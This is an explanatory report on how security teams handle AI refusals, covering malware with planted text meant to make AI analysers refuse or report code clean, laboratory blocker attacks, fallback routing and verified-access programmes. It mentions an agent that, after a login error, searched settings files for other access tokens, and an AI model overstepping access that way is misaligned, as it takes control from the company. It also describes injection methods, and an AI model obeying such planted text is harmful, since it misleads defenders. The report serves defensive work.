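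It is hard to know how many attacks the safeguards prevent. A criminal who gives up after a refusal leaves no break-in to investigate, so the captured logs come from attackers who carried on. The published cases therefore understate the benefit of refusals. They also understate the harm from failures that nobody noticed.

### What people conclude from the incidents

Hugging Face says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". An opinion piece in Cyber Security News similarly argues that the controls should exist but that a company's incident response shouldn't depend on getting an exception to them.

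After the Hugging Face incident, David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. In October he pointed to OpenCode as another company that had the same problem. The two cases support his complaint that safeguards blocked legitimate responders, but they don't show that providers should remove the safeguards, because attackers use the same hosted models and would also get fewer refusals.

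Many of the people making these arguments have something to sell. Forlini notes that Delangue's business depends on open-source AI and that he has opposed restrictions on it before. Hugging Face distributes the kind of open-weight models it advises companies to keep ready. OpenCode competes with Anthropic's Claude Code. Cisco, Cequence and Noma sell security products, and Hatagale's article ends by recommending his employer's testing services. Lee co-wrote a paper on the Hugging Face incident and tells his readers to discount his enthusiasm for it. The providers have interests too. PC Gamer's writer suspected that Anthropic's report on the criminals who used Claude was partly meant to show off how powerful its AI is.

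These interests give more reason to doubt the recommendations than to doubt the reports of refusals. Two companies with different businesses described the same problem three months apart, and Anthropic admits that such refusals happen. The claims about how much the refusals delayed work deserve more caution, because only the companies know how long they were held up.

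## Refusals that attackers provoke

The refusals at Hugging Face and OpenCode seem to have been accidental, since ordinary malicious code was enough to trigger the safeguards. But an attacker can also cause a refusal on purpose, because a defensive agent reads material the attacker wrote. The attacker who wrote the laptop's script, for example, could add a line meant only to make the model, or a classifier around it, decline the request. Security researchers call an attack that stops a service from working a denial of service. Here the attacker can stop the analysis without breaking anything, by triggering the provider's safeguard.

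### Making a model obey and making it refuse

A more familiar trick is to make the model obey the attacker. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes FRUITSHELL, a malicious PowerShell script that opens with a comment telling AI tools that the script only generates prime numbers and needs no analysis. The script contains no code for prime numbers. Comments have no effect when a program runs, so this one could only influence a reader. Over the next 15 months, Fetterman's team at Cisco Talos found the identical comment in nine more scripts from at least four attackers.

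If this trick works, the agent returns a wrong verdict, whereas a provoked refusal leaves it with no verdict. The two attacks also need different defences. Fetterman advises developers to build tools that always treat text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. A model that does this will ignore the claim about prime numbers, but a classifier may still block the request because it reacts to the subject of whatever the agent reads.

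In *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026), researchers at the internet company Cloudflare measured how well the first trick works. They took 100 scripts they knew to be malicious or abusive, added comments claiming that the code was safe, and ran seven models on them in 18,400 calls. With 20 comments, the weakest model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%. When the comments made up less than 1% of a file, detection across all the models dropped to 53%. File size may explain some of that drop, because comments make up a smaller share of a big file, and the models caught only 12–18% of files over 3 MB whatever the comments said.

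### Malware found in the wild

Security companies reported at least three cases in 2026 of malware with text that seems designed to make an AI refuse or give up.

In June, SentinelLabs described a macOS backdoor that it linked to North Korea. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage*, the program contained 38 fake system messages imitating the internal workings of an AI triage tool. The messages were meant to make the agent abort or refuse by reporting expired tokens, full disks and repeated failures. An agent that believed them would be reacting to false faults, so only some of the possible outcomes would be refusals on safety grounds.

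The same month, attackers put malicious packages on PyPI, the public repository of Python software. The packages opened with a request for help with biological and nuclear weapons, according to SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions*. The campaign also used a prompt telling any AI to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean, according to another company that examined it.

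The third case is a technique that the security company ESET named GuardBreaker. *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. The script downloads further malware, and the attackers had added a comment asking for help with a nuclear weapon. ESET believes they wanted an AI scanner to refuse and stop before it reached the malicious code. In other recent attacks, the group's malware checked for conventional analysis tools, so targeting AI tools would fit its habits.

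All three cases are evidence of what attackers intended, but not that they succeeded. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026), a post on a small security blog, notes that public reports don't name any AI model or product that GuardBreaker bypassed. Fetterman reports tests of techniques found in 84 malware samples collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. That figure covers attempts to influence AI analysis in general, so it can't be used as a refusal rate.

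### Laboratory experiments

Two years earlier, *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) had shown that an attacker could make safeguards block harmless requests, such as maths problems and programming questions. The attacker in the study could secretly add a short piece of text to everything a user sent. To create this text, the researchers' software started from an openly harmful request and repeatedly changed or deleted words, favouring versions that were short and looked innocent but still got the user's request blocked.

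The tests covered Llama Guard, a freely available classifier from Meta, and chat models that refuse in their own words. In some, the software could use the safeguard's internal parameters, and in others it could only send requests and read the replies.

| Target | What the attacker could use | Blocked, text at the end | Blocked, text at a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Internal parameters | 98.8% | 83.5% |
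| Llama Guard 3 | Replies only | 85.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Replies only | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Replies only | 15.5% | 12.0% |

Text tuned on Llama Guard 3 worked on 65.8% of requests to the previous version of Llama Guard but on only 0.7% of requests to GPT-4o. A malware author who doesn't know which model will read his file would therefore gain little from such tuning. The attack also worked less well on long requests, and an agent's conversation is usually much longer than the prompts in the experiment, which ran to about 3,000 characters.

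A malware author also has an easier job because the text doesn't need to be disguised. Zhang and colleagues needed their text to escape the notice of a person checking the user's settings. On Llama Guard 3, their success rate was already high before their software had disguised the harmful request. UAC-0099 did not disguise its request. An openly forbidden request also has a better chance of triggering refusals from many models, because most providers prohibit the same few things.

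The researchers tried to make the safeguard less sensitive to planted text with two defences from work on jailbreaks. Both reduced the attack's success, but the safeguard then caught fewer than 30% of the requests that really were harmful.

In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) planted the text in a document. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up documents relevant to a question and passes them to a model along with the question. A defensive agent does something similar when it looks up old cases, and the researchers list company network logs among the collections an attacker might add to.

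Researchers added one "blocker" document to a collection of millions. It began with the user's question, so that the software would retrieve it, followed by 50 tokens of filler. Their program swapped the filler tokens one at a time and kept whichever change brought the system's answer closest to a refusal. The system retrieved five documents per question, so up to four genuine ones still reached the model, but the six small open-weight models stopped answering between 28% and 73% of the questions they had answered before, depending on the set-up.

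Some of those non-answers said that the documents lacked the information, so not all were safety refusals. The attacker also had to know the exact question and query the system repeatedly while tuning the document, which an intruder can rarely do with another company's security agent. A document tuned on one small model blocked at most 19% of answers from another. Documents tuned directly against GPT-4o blocked answers to one question in ten.

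Shafran and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on a standard safety benchmark tended to be easier to block. They argue that a refusal is harder to spot than a false answer, because nobody can fact-check it and models often decline questions.

Both experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so they can't show how often a planted line would stop an agent running on a current hosted model. They also provide little evidence about the filters that providers now run around their models.

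### Attacks that are possible but unproven

An attacker can reach the agent without getting a file onto a laptop. A web server's log records some of the text that visitors send, so anyone who can visit the site can send text to an agent that reads the log. Text that provokes a refusal could block even log analysis, which the models in Campbell and colleagues' study never refused.

If a harness feeds a night's alerts into a single conversation, one planted line can also block every later request, including those about other cases. An attacker who sent enough files with such lines might get the whole organisation's access revoked, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it treats text from files, so outsiders can't tell whether this would work.

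Verified access may not help much, because it relaxes restrictions on security work, and attackers can plant requests about other subjects, such as weapons. A model could still refuse to help a security team that has permission to analyse malware if the malware contains a comment with such a request.

Providers also publish test inputs that deliberately trigger a refusal, so that developers can check how their software reacts. Security teams should use them for that, but an attacker could paste one into a malicious file. The attacker would then have a trigger that the provider had already tested, at least on its own models.

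### Keeping the analysis going

ESET advises companies to find out what their AI tools do when they refuse, according to ITmedia's Japanese-language report *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026). No single model should be able to declare code safe, and a missing answer should trigger further checks. In the laptop case, the harness would record the refusal as a security event, along with the script and its source, and keep the case open.

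The policy category of a refusal can help show whether an attacker provoked it. If a model refuses a malware investigation, it will normally do so under the category for cyber harm. If a script from an accountant's laptop produces a refusal about weapons, somebody has probably planted text in the script. A security team should also check whether refusals cluster around one file or sender.

The harness can limit the damage by analysing each file in its own conversation, so that a planted line stops work only on that file. The main agent then receives only a short result, such as a verdict and a list of web addresses. That result shouldn't quote the suspicious text, or the main conversation may be blocked too. However, an agent that looks at one file at a time can miss connections between files.

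SentinelLabs goes further and tells developers to be ready to keep hostile content out of the model entirely. For a script like UAC-0099's, software could remove the comments before the model sees them, since they don't affect what the code does. The harness should keep the original script, because a comment aimed at AI tools is evidence. Other text in a program may affect how it runs, so removing it is less safe.

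The most dependable protection is a way to analyse files without a language model. Socket, the company that examined the PyPI packages, says the planted text doesn't defeat ordinary detection and mainly threatens systems that send a file to a model before doing anything else. Rules that search for known patterns still work, as do tools that unscramble code or watch what it does. The team could run the laptop's script in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, and record which addresses it contacts. This test can also fail, because some malware detects sandboxes and does nothing malicious inside them, but a planted request about weapons won't block the test.

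In Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026), Juraj Janosik, ESET's head of AI, says that some of these methods may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. ESET sells such products, but Socket's account of the PyPI packages supports his point.

Attackers can also exploit the use of human review as a last resort. ESET warns that they could steer agents towards actions that need human review, to cause delays. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that*, an opinion piece, agrees that a refusal should go to a person but notes that the wait may give the attacker time to finish. If an analyst needed an hour per file, an attacker who emailed 100 harmless files, each with a planted line, would create 100 hours of work with little effort. The automatic checks should therefore come first, so that only the files they can't settle reach the analyst.

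### Reading a refusal as a clue

A refusal may also be evidence about the material that caused it. In October 2026, *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, from the security company CrowdStrike, proposed "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery", the idea that a reaction from a model's safeguards may indicate a problem that defenders can interpret and act on. For instance, if a model refuses to work on a piece of code, the code may contain a flaw worth fixing.

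A refusal is stronger evidence that a script is malicious when the model rarely refuses harmless ones. In the earlier example, one script in 200 is malicious, and the model refuses 90% of the malicious scripts and 2% of the harmless ones. About 18% of the refused scripts would then be malicious, compared with 0.5% of all scripts. That is a good reason to examine refused scripts first, although more than four in five would still be harmless. If the model refused a third of both kinds, a refused script would be no more likely to be malicious than any other.

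CyberDualEval can't show whether a refusal indicates a software flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to analyse nearly half of the programs, but every program in the test had a known flaw. Researchers would also need the refusal rate for similar programs without flaws. Even if refusals reliably indicated flaws, they wouldn't show where the flaws were, and the link could change whenever the provider adjusted its filters.

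An attacker can plant text that provokes a refusal in any file, so a refusal is weaker evidence of a flaw. It is stronger evidence of an attacker, since there is no reason for an ordinary script to contain a request for help with a weapon. A team can also search for such text directly, without waiting for a refusal. Fetterman's team does this, and he argues that text aimed at an AI is always detectable because it has to be in plain language. The search works well for blatant requests like UAC-0099's. It would work less well for text like Zhang and colleagues', which could be a short string of odd words, or for a line that becomes readable only after the agent has decoded the script. The search should therefore run again on whatever the agent decodes, before the model reads it.

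## Handling a refusal while the agent is running

Whether an attacker provoked the refusal or the script triggered it by accident, the harness has to respond within minutes, and at night there may be nobody to ask. Coding agents already have a routine for ordinary faults. Claude Code retries server errors, timeouts and dropped connections up to ten times, waiting longer each time, according to Anthropic's *Error reference*. This works because a busy server usually recovers, but it doesn't suit a refusal because the blocked script stays the same on every attempt. Retries can also count towards the customer's rate limit, the cap on how much it can send in a given time. Anthropic didn't count refusals that came before any output towards this limit in June 2026, but it did by November.

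### The recovery routine

Anthropic and OpenAI each document parts of a recovery routine for refusals. The version below combines those parts with precautions a security team would need. The routine runs in the harness so that it still works when the model refuses.

1. Detect the refusal. Read the provider's structured signals, then the text of the reply, then check that the work was done, because each check catches refusals that the previous one misses.
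2. Save the case outside the conversation and mark the step incomplete. If the recovery itself crashes, the record will still be correct.
3. Identify what refused. Resending may fix a classifier block, but it could prolong an account-wide restriction.
4. Use the provider's documented recovery once. The provider has approved it, and repeating it would probably bring the same result.
5. If that fails, run a fixed procedure that a person approved in advance, such as isolating the laptop from the network. This limits the damage without needing a model.
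6. Escalate to a named person with a deadline, and page someone else if it passes. Otherwise one missed call can stall the case all night.
7. Report what the agent did not do, before what it found. People who read only a summary tend to assume that the agent did everything it was meant to.

The structured signals in step 1 (stop reasons and error codes) miss refusals written in the model's own words, and phrase searches miss polite ones. The check on the work doesn't depend on wording. For the laptop's script, the harness could require the model to list the web addresses the script contacts, decode the script with ordinary software where possible, and confirm that each address appears in it. Refusals and most guesses would fail this check. An analysis that missed a second stage hidden in the script would still pass, so the check can't replace a test of the model's accuracy.

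The saved record should hold the original script, the timeline so far and every action the agent has taken, so that the harness can continue the case in a clean conversation. It should also hold the details a support team will ask for. When an approved customer's request still fails, OpenAI asks for the exact model, the organisation and project, the controls in force, the request ID, the time, and the error with any secrets removed.

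Step 3 decides what the harness may do next:

| What refused | Automatic response | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The model, in its own words | Send the request once to an approved fallback model | Fixed procedure, then a person |
| An Anthropic classifier | Use Anthropic's documented fallback | Fixed procedure, then a person |
| An OpenAI request block | Stop resending and use another approved tool | Fixed procedure, then a person |
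| OpenAI's misalignment monitor | Don't retry; list the actions already taken | A person reviews them |
| Loss of account access | Stop sending to that account and move every open case elsewhere | Fixed procedure, then a person, who contacts the provider |
| The company's own permission rule | None | A person decides |

The list omits applying for verified access because it takes too long. Anthropic's fastest review has a target of two days, and approved users can still be refused.

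### Fallback to another Claude model

Anthropic's server-side fallback can carry out step 4 for developers who add one setting to the request. If a classifier declines the request, Anthropic's system runs it on the model Anthropic recommends for that type of refusal and returns a single response. Developers can instead name up to three substitute models, which the system tries in order.

Only a few models can take over a refused request. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, a request that Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5 declines can go to Opus 5 or Opus 4.8. A request that Opus 5 declines can go only to Opus 4.8, and one that Sonnet 5.5 declines can go to Sonnet 5.

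With client-side fallback, Anthropic's programming library does the same job on the customer's machine. It detects the refusal, resends the request to the next model on a list and keeps the conversation with whichever model accepts. This version works on every platform, including Amazon's cloud, where the server-side version isn't available. Developers can also write the retry by hand. In the method AWS describes, they take a token from the refusal and send the same conversation and tools to the second model with the token attached. The token refunds the extra cost of loading a long conversation into a new model. It expires after five minutes, and the conversation has to match exactly, so a harness that adds an explanation to the retry loses the refund.

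Several gaps matter to a security team:

- Haiku 5.5 has no server-side fallback, so a team that uses this model for quick triage has to set up the client-side version.
- Requests submitted as a batch can't use server-side fallback. The harness has to collect the refused ones and send them again.
- Some types of refusal have no recommended substitute. One is a request for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning, which Anthropic tells developers to fix by changing the prompt.
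- Only a classifier triggers the server-side version. If the model declines in its own words, the refusal comes back as a finished answer.
- An agent that calls other agents has to set up fallback for each of them, because the setting doesn't carry over.

Fallback can also fail during a serious incident. If the substitute has reached its rate limit, Anthropic skips the second attempt and returns the refusal. For example, if the classifier declines 20 requests a minute about malicious files and the company's limit on the substitute is 10 requests a minute, the agents will still receive half the refusals. A test with one file when traffic is low wouldn't reveal this. Anthropic advises customers to set the substitute's limits high enough to handle the refusals they expect.

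Anthropic says the substitute may be less capable but doesn't publish how much accuracy a customer loses. In CyberDualEval, Opus 4.8's success rate on the safe requests it accepted was about 18 percentage points lower than Opus 5.5's. The two models accepted different requests, so this gap is only a rough guide. Opus 4.8 also refused most of the harmless demonstrations, so it may well refuse the second attempt too.

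The substitute also loses some of the first model's work. Claude models write working notes, which Anthropic calls thinking blocks, before they answer. When Opus 4.8 takes over from Opus 5.5, Anthropic's system drops these notes because the older model can't read them. Opus 4.8 still has the log searches and the earlier replies. But if Opus 5.5 had ruled out a routine software update as the cause of the alert and recorded this only in its notes, Opus 4.8 might investigate the update again or conclude that it was the cause. The agent should therefore write each conclusion and its evidence into the saved case as it goes.

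If the classifier stops a streamed answer partway through, the substitute model continues from the text already written, so a single analysis can come from two models. Without streaming, the substitute starts the answer over. A team that wants to know which model produced a verdict may prefer to turn streaming off for malware analysis.

### A gateway to a model the company controls

Anthropic's fallback keeps the request with the provider that declined it. Cisco Talos proposes a "hybrid fallback" that avoids this. A company keeps its hosted model for most work and puts a gateway, software that all requests pass through, in front of it. When the gateway detects a refusal, it sends the prompt to a smaller model that the company controls and that has few restrictions. This would still work if the company lost access to its account with the provider.

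Cisco Talos promises a "guaranteed response" in its essay, but that response can be wrong. Cisco Talos acknowledges that the main difficulty is keeping the two models' interpretations of a prompt consistent. One model might classify a script as malicious because it hides its contents, while the other might require evidence of harm. The verdict would then depend on whether a filter blocked the request.

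The inconsistency would affect most of the malicious scripts, where errors matter most. In the earlier example of a model that refuses 90% of malicious scripts and 2% of harmless ones, the gateway would send only about one script in 40 to the smaller model, but that would include 90% of the malicious ones. If the smaller model missed half of the malicious scripts it received, the company would miss 45% of all malicious scripts. A comparison on ordinary scripts would hardly show the problem, because almost all of those are harmless. The team needs to test the smaller model on known malware, require both models to answer in the same format, and record which one gave each verdict.

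A gateway can also pass on requests that the provider was right to refuse. Suppose text planted in a file takes over the agent, which then asks for help attacking another company's server. The hosted model declines, but the gateway forwards the request to a second model, which may comply. Cisco Talos argues for safeguards that the organisation sets itself. The organisation could restrict the gateway to forwarding a short list of tasks, such as explaining a script. It could also give the second model no tools, so that the model can write an analysis but can't act on the network.

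The company also has to maintain two systems. Cisco Talos considers this a smaller burden than hosting everything, but a gateway that nobody has tested for six months may fail when the team needs it.

### Rewording the request automatically

When a model refuses an analyst's question in a chat, she rewords it, and few people would object. A harness that reworded refused requests would restore the repair that Campbell and colleagues say agents lack. Providers sometimes suggest rewording. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum for the coding tool Cursor, a user quotes a block message that ends "Try a less sensitive prompt." Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also states that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". An honest customer therefore has good reason to think that asking again in clearer terms is acceptable.

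Rewording a refused request becomes a problem when software does it automatically. A program can generate many versions of the request and send them one after another until one is accepted, without checking why the first was refused or whether the accepted version is still true. A criminal who wanted help with an attack could run the same program, and the provider, which sees only the requests, would have little basis for telling the criminal from the defender.

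Under the same policy, Anthropic forbids users to bypass its guardrails intentionally without prior authorisation. If it suspects a violation, it may slow, limit, suspend or end the user's access, and it may not reverse the decision even if the user meant well. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about one for every ten appeals. These figures cover every kind of misuse, so they don't measure how often security teams lose their accounts by mistake. But a team that lets its harness search for wording the model will accept, in order to complete one step, risks losing access for every agent on the account.

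Adding true context once is different from rewording a request repeatedly with the model's acceptance as the only test. A person writes the context in advance, stating which company owns the laptop, who authorised the investigation and what the result is for. The harness adds this text to the request without changing the evidence, sends the request once and treats the model's answer as final.

If the context is true and helpful, though, it belongs in the first request, once the team has checked that it doesn't increase refusals. A second request is then useful mainly when the investigation has turned up a relevant new fact. For prompts that ask for internal reasoning, Anthropic advises contacting support if the model also declines the reworded request, which is a sensible limit for other cases too.

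The harness has to enforce this limit, because an agent may start searching for a wording that won't be refused, even if nobody planned it. If a main agent asks a malware agent about the script and is refused, it may ask again in different words, as it would after any unhelpful reply. A counter shared by all the agents on the case, allowing one extra request per step, would stop this.

### Blocks that the company sets itself

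The company that runs the agent also sets limits, for example that no agent may change the payroll server. If such a rule blocks a step, the agent must treat the decision as final and the harness must refer the step to a person. An agent that works around the rule is disobeying the company, which decides what may happen on its own network. A provider's refusal is different because it limits only what that provider's model will help with, and the company may be free to get that help elsewhere.

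Coding agents already work roughly like this. Anthropic's Claude Code applies the user's explicit rules before any automated judgement about whether an action is safe. OpenAI's Codex can use a second agent to review actions that would cross a boundary, such as contacting a new website. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, after a denial Codex tells the main agent not to pursue the same result by another route. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask the user. In an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI, the reviewer checked 720 of 10,000 actions and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

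The instruction is needed because capable agents look for ways round an obstacle. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, based on Anthropic's internal incident log, of an agent that got a login error and began searching settings files for other access tokens. During a break-in, a security team would struggle to tell this behaviour from the intruder's.

An automated reviewer won't catch every such attempt. In Anthropic's tests, its reviewer let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. The most important limits should therefore be set through ordinary account permissions, which don't depend on a model's judgement. If the agent's account has no rights on the payroll server, the agent can't use that account to make changes there, even if it persuades the reviewer to approve them.

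Both companies also limit repeated attempts. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. Anthropic stops Claude Code after three in a row or 20 in total and hands the decision to the user. If Claude Code is running without a screen and has no user to ask, the process ends. For an unattended security agent, that would leave the investigation abandoned unless the harness detects the exit and pages someone.

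When the person does answer, the approval should be narrow. OpenAI lets a Codex user approve one retry of a denied action, and the approval covers only that exact action, not similar ones later. With the same limit, an analyst could let the agent read one file on the payroll server without giving it access to the whole server.

### When nobody answers

A page to the person on call should contain one decision to make, the evidence, the actions already taken and what will happen at the deadline. Pages also have to be rare. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 93% of the permission requests they saw, and it warns that people stop paying attention when they get too many requests.

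For sensitive security actions, OpenAI advises developers to pause high-risk changes for human approval and to "fail closed" (block the action) when no review is available. This is a good rule for deleting files, but if the action would have cut off an intruder, blocking it lets the intruder continue. A fixed procedure avoids this problem because a person has already reviewed it, before the emergency.

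Anthropic's Usage Policy has a similar requirement for customers who use Claude to control dangerous equipment. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services, and something other than the model must enforce its operating limits. An isolated laptop is a reasonable equivalent of a safe state.

Whether a step can run unattended depends on how quickly someone can undo it, how much disruption it causes while it lasts and whether it destroys evidence. The table applies these tests to common containment steps, although the answers will differ between companies.

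| Step | Can someone undo it? | Run unattended? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate an office laptop, keeping the security team's connection | Yes, in minutes | Yes |
| Sign out an ordinary user and suspend the account | Yes, but the user can't work meanwhile | Yes |
| Block one web address | Yes, though it may break a service the company needs | Yes, with an expiry time |
| Isolate a shared server | Yes, but the outage may do lasting harm | Only if the server's owner agreed beforehand |
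| Shut down a machine | It restarts, but evidence in its memory is gone | No |
| Change the password of an account that other programs use | Only by updating every program | No |
| Delete suspicious files or wipe a machine | Not reliably | No |

Being able to undo an action isn't enough. An engineer can reconnect a hospital server in a minute, but doctors will still have spent an hour unable to see test results.

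A refusal alone should not trigger the procedure. In the earlier example, with about 200 refusals a year and one real intruder among them, isolating a laptop after every refusal would needlessly cut off 199 people. If a fallback model answered half of the 200 requests, and tools that use no language model resolved four in five of the rest, only 20 cases would remain. The company can reduce the number further by requiring a second sign of trouble, such as a document that started PowerShell.

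The harness also needs a cap on how many machines it may isolate in an hour. Otherwise, an attacker who knew about the procedure could email a hundred employees files that provoke refusals, and the harness would disconnect their machines. Once the harness reaches the cap, it should stop isolating machines and page someone urgently. But it shouldn't end an existing isolation just because a deadline has passed, since an intruder may be waiting for the machine to reconnect.

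### One night with and without the routine

The times below are illustrative and assume that a classifier blocks the script, the fallback model also refuses, and the first person on call sleeps through the page. The intruder needs 2 hours and 50 minutes to get from the laptop to the company's servers, as in the faster of the two earlier scenarios.

| Time | Without the routine | With the routine |
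|---|---|---|
| 03:00 | An alert arrives and the agent searches the laptop's logs | The same |
| 03:02 | The harness sends the script to the model and a classifier blocks it | The same |
| 03:03 | The harness stores the empty reply as the analysis | The harness saves the case, marks the analysis incomplete and tries the fallback model |
| 03:04 | The agent checks the addresses in the logs and finds none on a list of known threats | The fallback model refuses |
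| 03:05 | The agent writes its report | The harness isolates the laptop, suspends the accountant's account and runs the script on an isolated test machine |
| 03:06 | The report finds no malicious activity and the harness closes the case | The harness pages the analyst on call and asks for a reply by 03:21 |
| 03:21 | Nothing happens | Nobody has replied, so the harness pages a second analyst |
| 03:36 | Nothing happens | The second analyst is at her computer |
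| 04:36 | Nothing happens | She has worked out what the script does and blocks the address it downloads from across the company |
| 05:50 | The intruder has administrator rights on the servers | The laptop is still isolated |
| 07:00 | The day shift sees a closed case | The day shift reads which step the agent could not do and who did it |

The routine saves the most time at 03:05. If the harness had only paged people, the second analyst could not have isolated the laptop before 03:36, too late to stop an intruder who needs half an hour. Isolating it after five minutes stops him as long as he still depends on the laptop or the accountant's account. If he has already stolen another employee's password, he can continue from elsewhere.

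If the script turns out to be harmless, the accountant's laptop was offline for an hour and a half while she slept, and the analyst lost part of a night. The same mistake at three in the afternoon at the end of the tax year would be more disruptive, so the company might give people a few minutes to respond before isolating a laptop during office hours.

If the fallback model had answered at 03:04, the harness could have checked the result and used it to decide to isolate the laptop. The harness would still have needed to record that the weaker model did the analysis, so that someone could repeat it in the morning.

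### What to log and test

Cisco Talos advises companies to start by auditing their refusal rate. A single figure can mislead, so the team should track several:

- **Refusal rate by task:** the share of steps that met a refusal, counted separately for malware analysis, log searches and so on. The team should count steps and not requests, because each retry adds a request. Known malware needs its own figure.
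- **Time to recovery:** the time from the first refusal to a result that passes the harness's checks. The slowest cases matter more than the average, and the team should list cases that never recovered separately, since leaving them out would make the figure look better. Time to containment is a separate measure.
- **Steps falsely marked complete:** the share of supposedly finished steps for which a person can find no evidence of the work. If a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen steps and finds no false ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.
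- **Escalations:** how many pages the team gets, and how many it answers before the deadline.

Anthropic suggests logging one event for every refusal and another for every response from a fallback model, then raising an alarm when the two counts differ. This is a useful start, but the totals can hide a failure because, under sticky routing, the fallback model's later replies also count as fallback responses. If only six of ten refusals recovered, the log could still contain 12 fallback responses. The harness should instead number each step and check that every refused step later produced a result.

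To test the routine, the team can replace the model with a small program that returns each kind of refusal in turn, including a polite one in plain text and an answer that stops halfway. The team should also test a substitute that has reached its rate limit, a subagent with no fallback of its own and an account that has lost access. At least one test should run at night with the first analyst's phone switched off. The tests should be repeated whenever the team changes the model, because a new model may refuse different requests and permit different substitutes.

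## Verified access and self-hosted models

The recovery routine is less likely to end with a phone call at night if the team already has a model that will explain the script. To prepare, a company can apply for verified access, in which a provider checks who its security staff are and then reduces refusals for them, or it can run an open-weight model itself. The provider still decides what its model will do under verified access, while a company that runs its own model makes that decision itself but loses the provider's protections.

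### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a dual-use request. The purpose isn't clear from the wording, so OpenAI decided to check the person asking.

By June, the programme had split into two levels, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*. Most approved defenders got the general model GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals. A smaller group got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, built for authorized attacks such as penetration tests.

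The current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, date from 10 August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says that Blue removes the system-level safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves the refusals the model learned in training. Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version OpenAI trained to refuse less. OpenAI lists malware analysis and incident response under Blue, so the laptop investigation falls under that tier.

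OpenAI measured the difference with an internal test of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outside filters hardly changed the result, so on these requests the obstacle was the model's own training. The test covers offensive work, so it is weak evidence of how Blue would handle the laptop's script. The announcement gives no completion rate for malware analysis, so a team would have to measure that on its own samples.

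A more permissive model can perform worse. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI asked both to find flaws in software and write them up. OpenAI attributes the lower score to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter, less detailed reports.

A company that applies must fill in a form and prove that it is a real business. OpenAI then reviews whether it is suitable. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be adults on a paid plan, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Red is for organisations that do authorized offensive work, and the newer GPT-6 Cyber requires both Red and a further approval.

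A defender on Blue can't get reduced refusals on OpenAI's newest models. As of November, Blue reduced refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and both GPT-6.2 models kept their standard safeguards unless the customer had Red. A hospital security team that does only defensive work would therefore have to use an older model to get fewer refusals. If it upgraded its agent from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol, the old refusals could return even though its access settings hadn't changed. OpenAI says it is working on extending Blue to Astra.

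### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's programme at first offered a single level of reduced blocking for its Opus and Sonnet models. Since October 2026, Anthropic has had three tiers:

| Tier | Intended work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
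| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

For Defense Access, a company supplies its registration details, verifies its identity, describes its security work and confirms that it uses multi-factor authentication. Red Team Access requires evidence such as testers' professional certificates or a redacted report from an earlier test. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government. A company that applies for a higher tier can use a lower tier it qualifies for while it waits.

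A legitimate company with real defenders can still fail an application for verified access. Anthropic says in its October description that it considers whether a government could compel the applicant to hand over its access, and that it is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass data destruction. In a September email to a customer, Anthropic (2026) said it would keep blocking ransomware development regardless of the customer's status, and pointed to a form for reporting blocks on approved work. Safeguards outside cybersecurity also stay in place.

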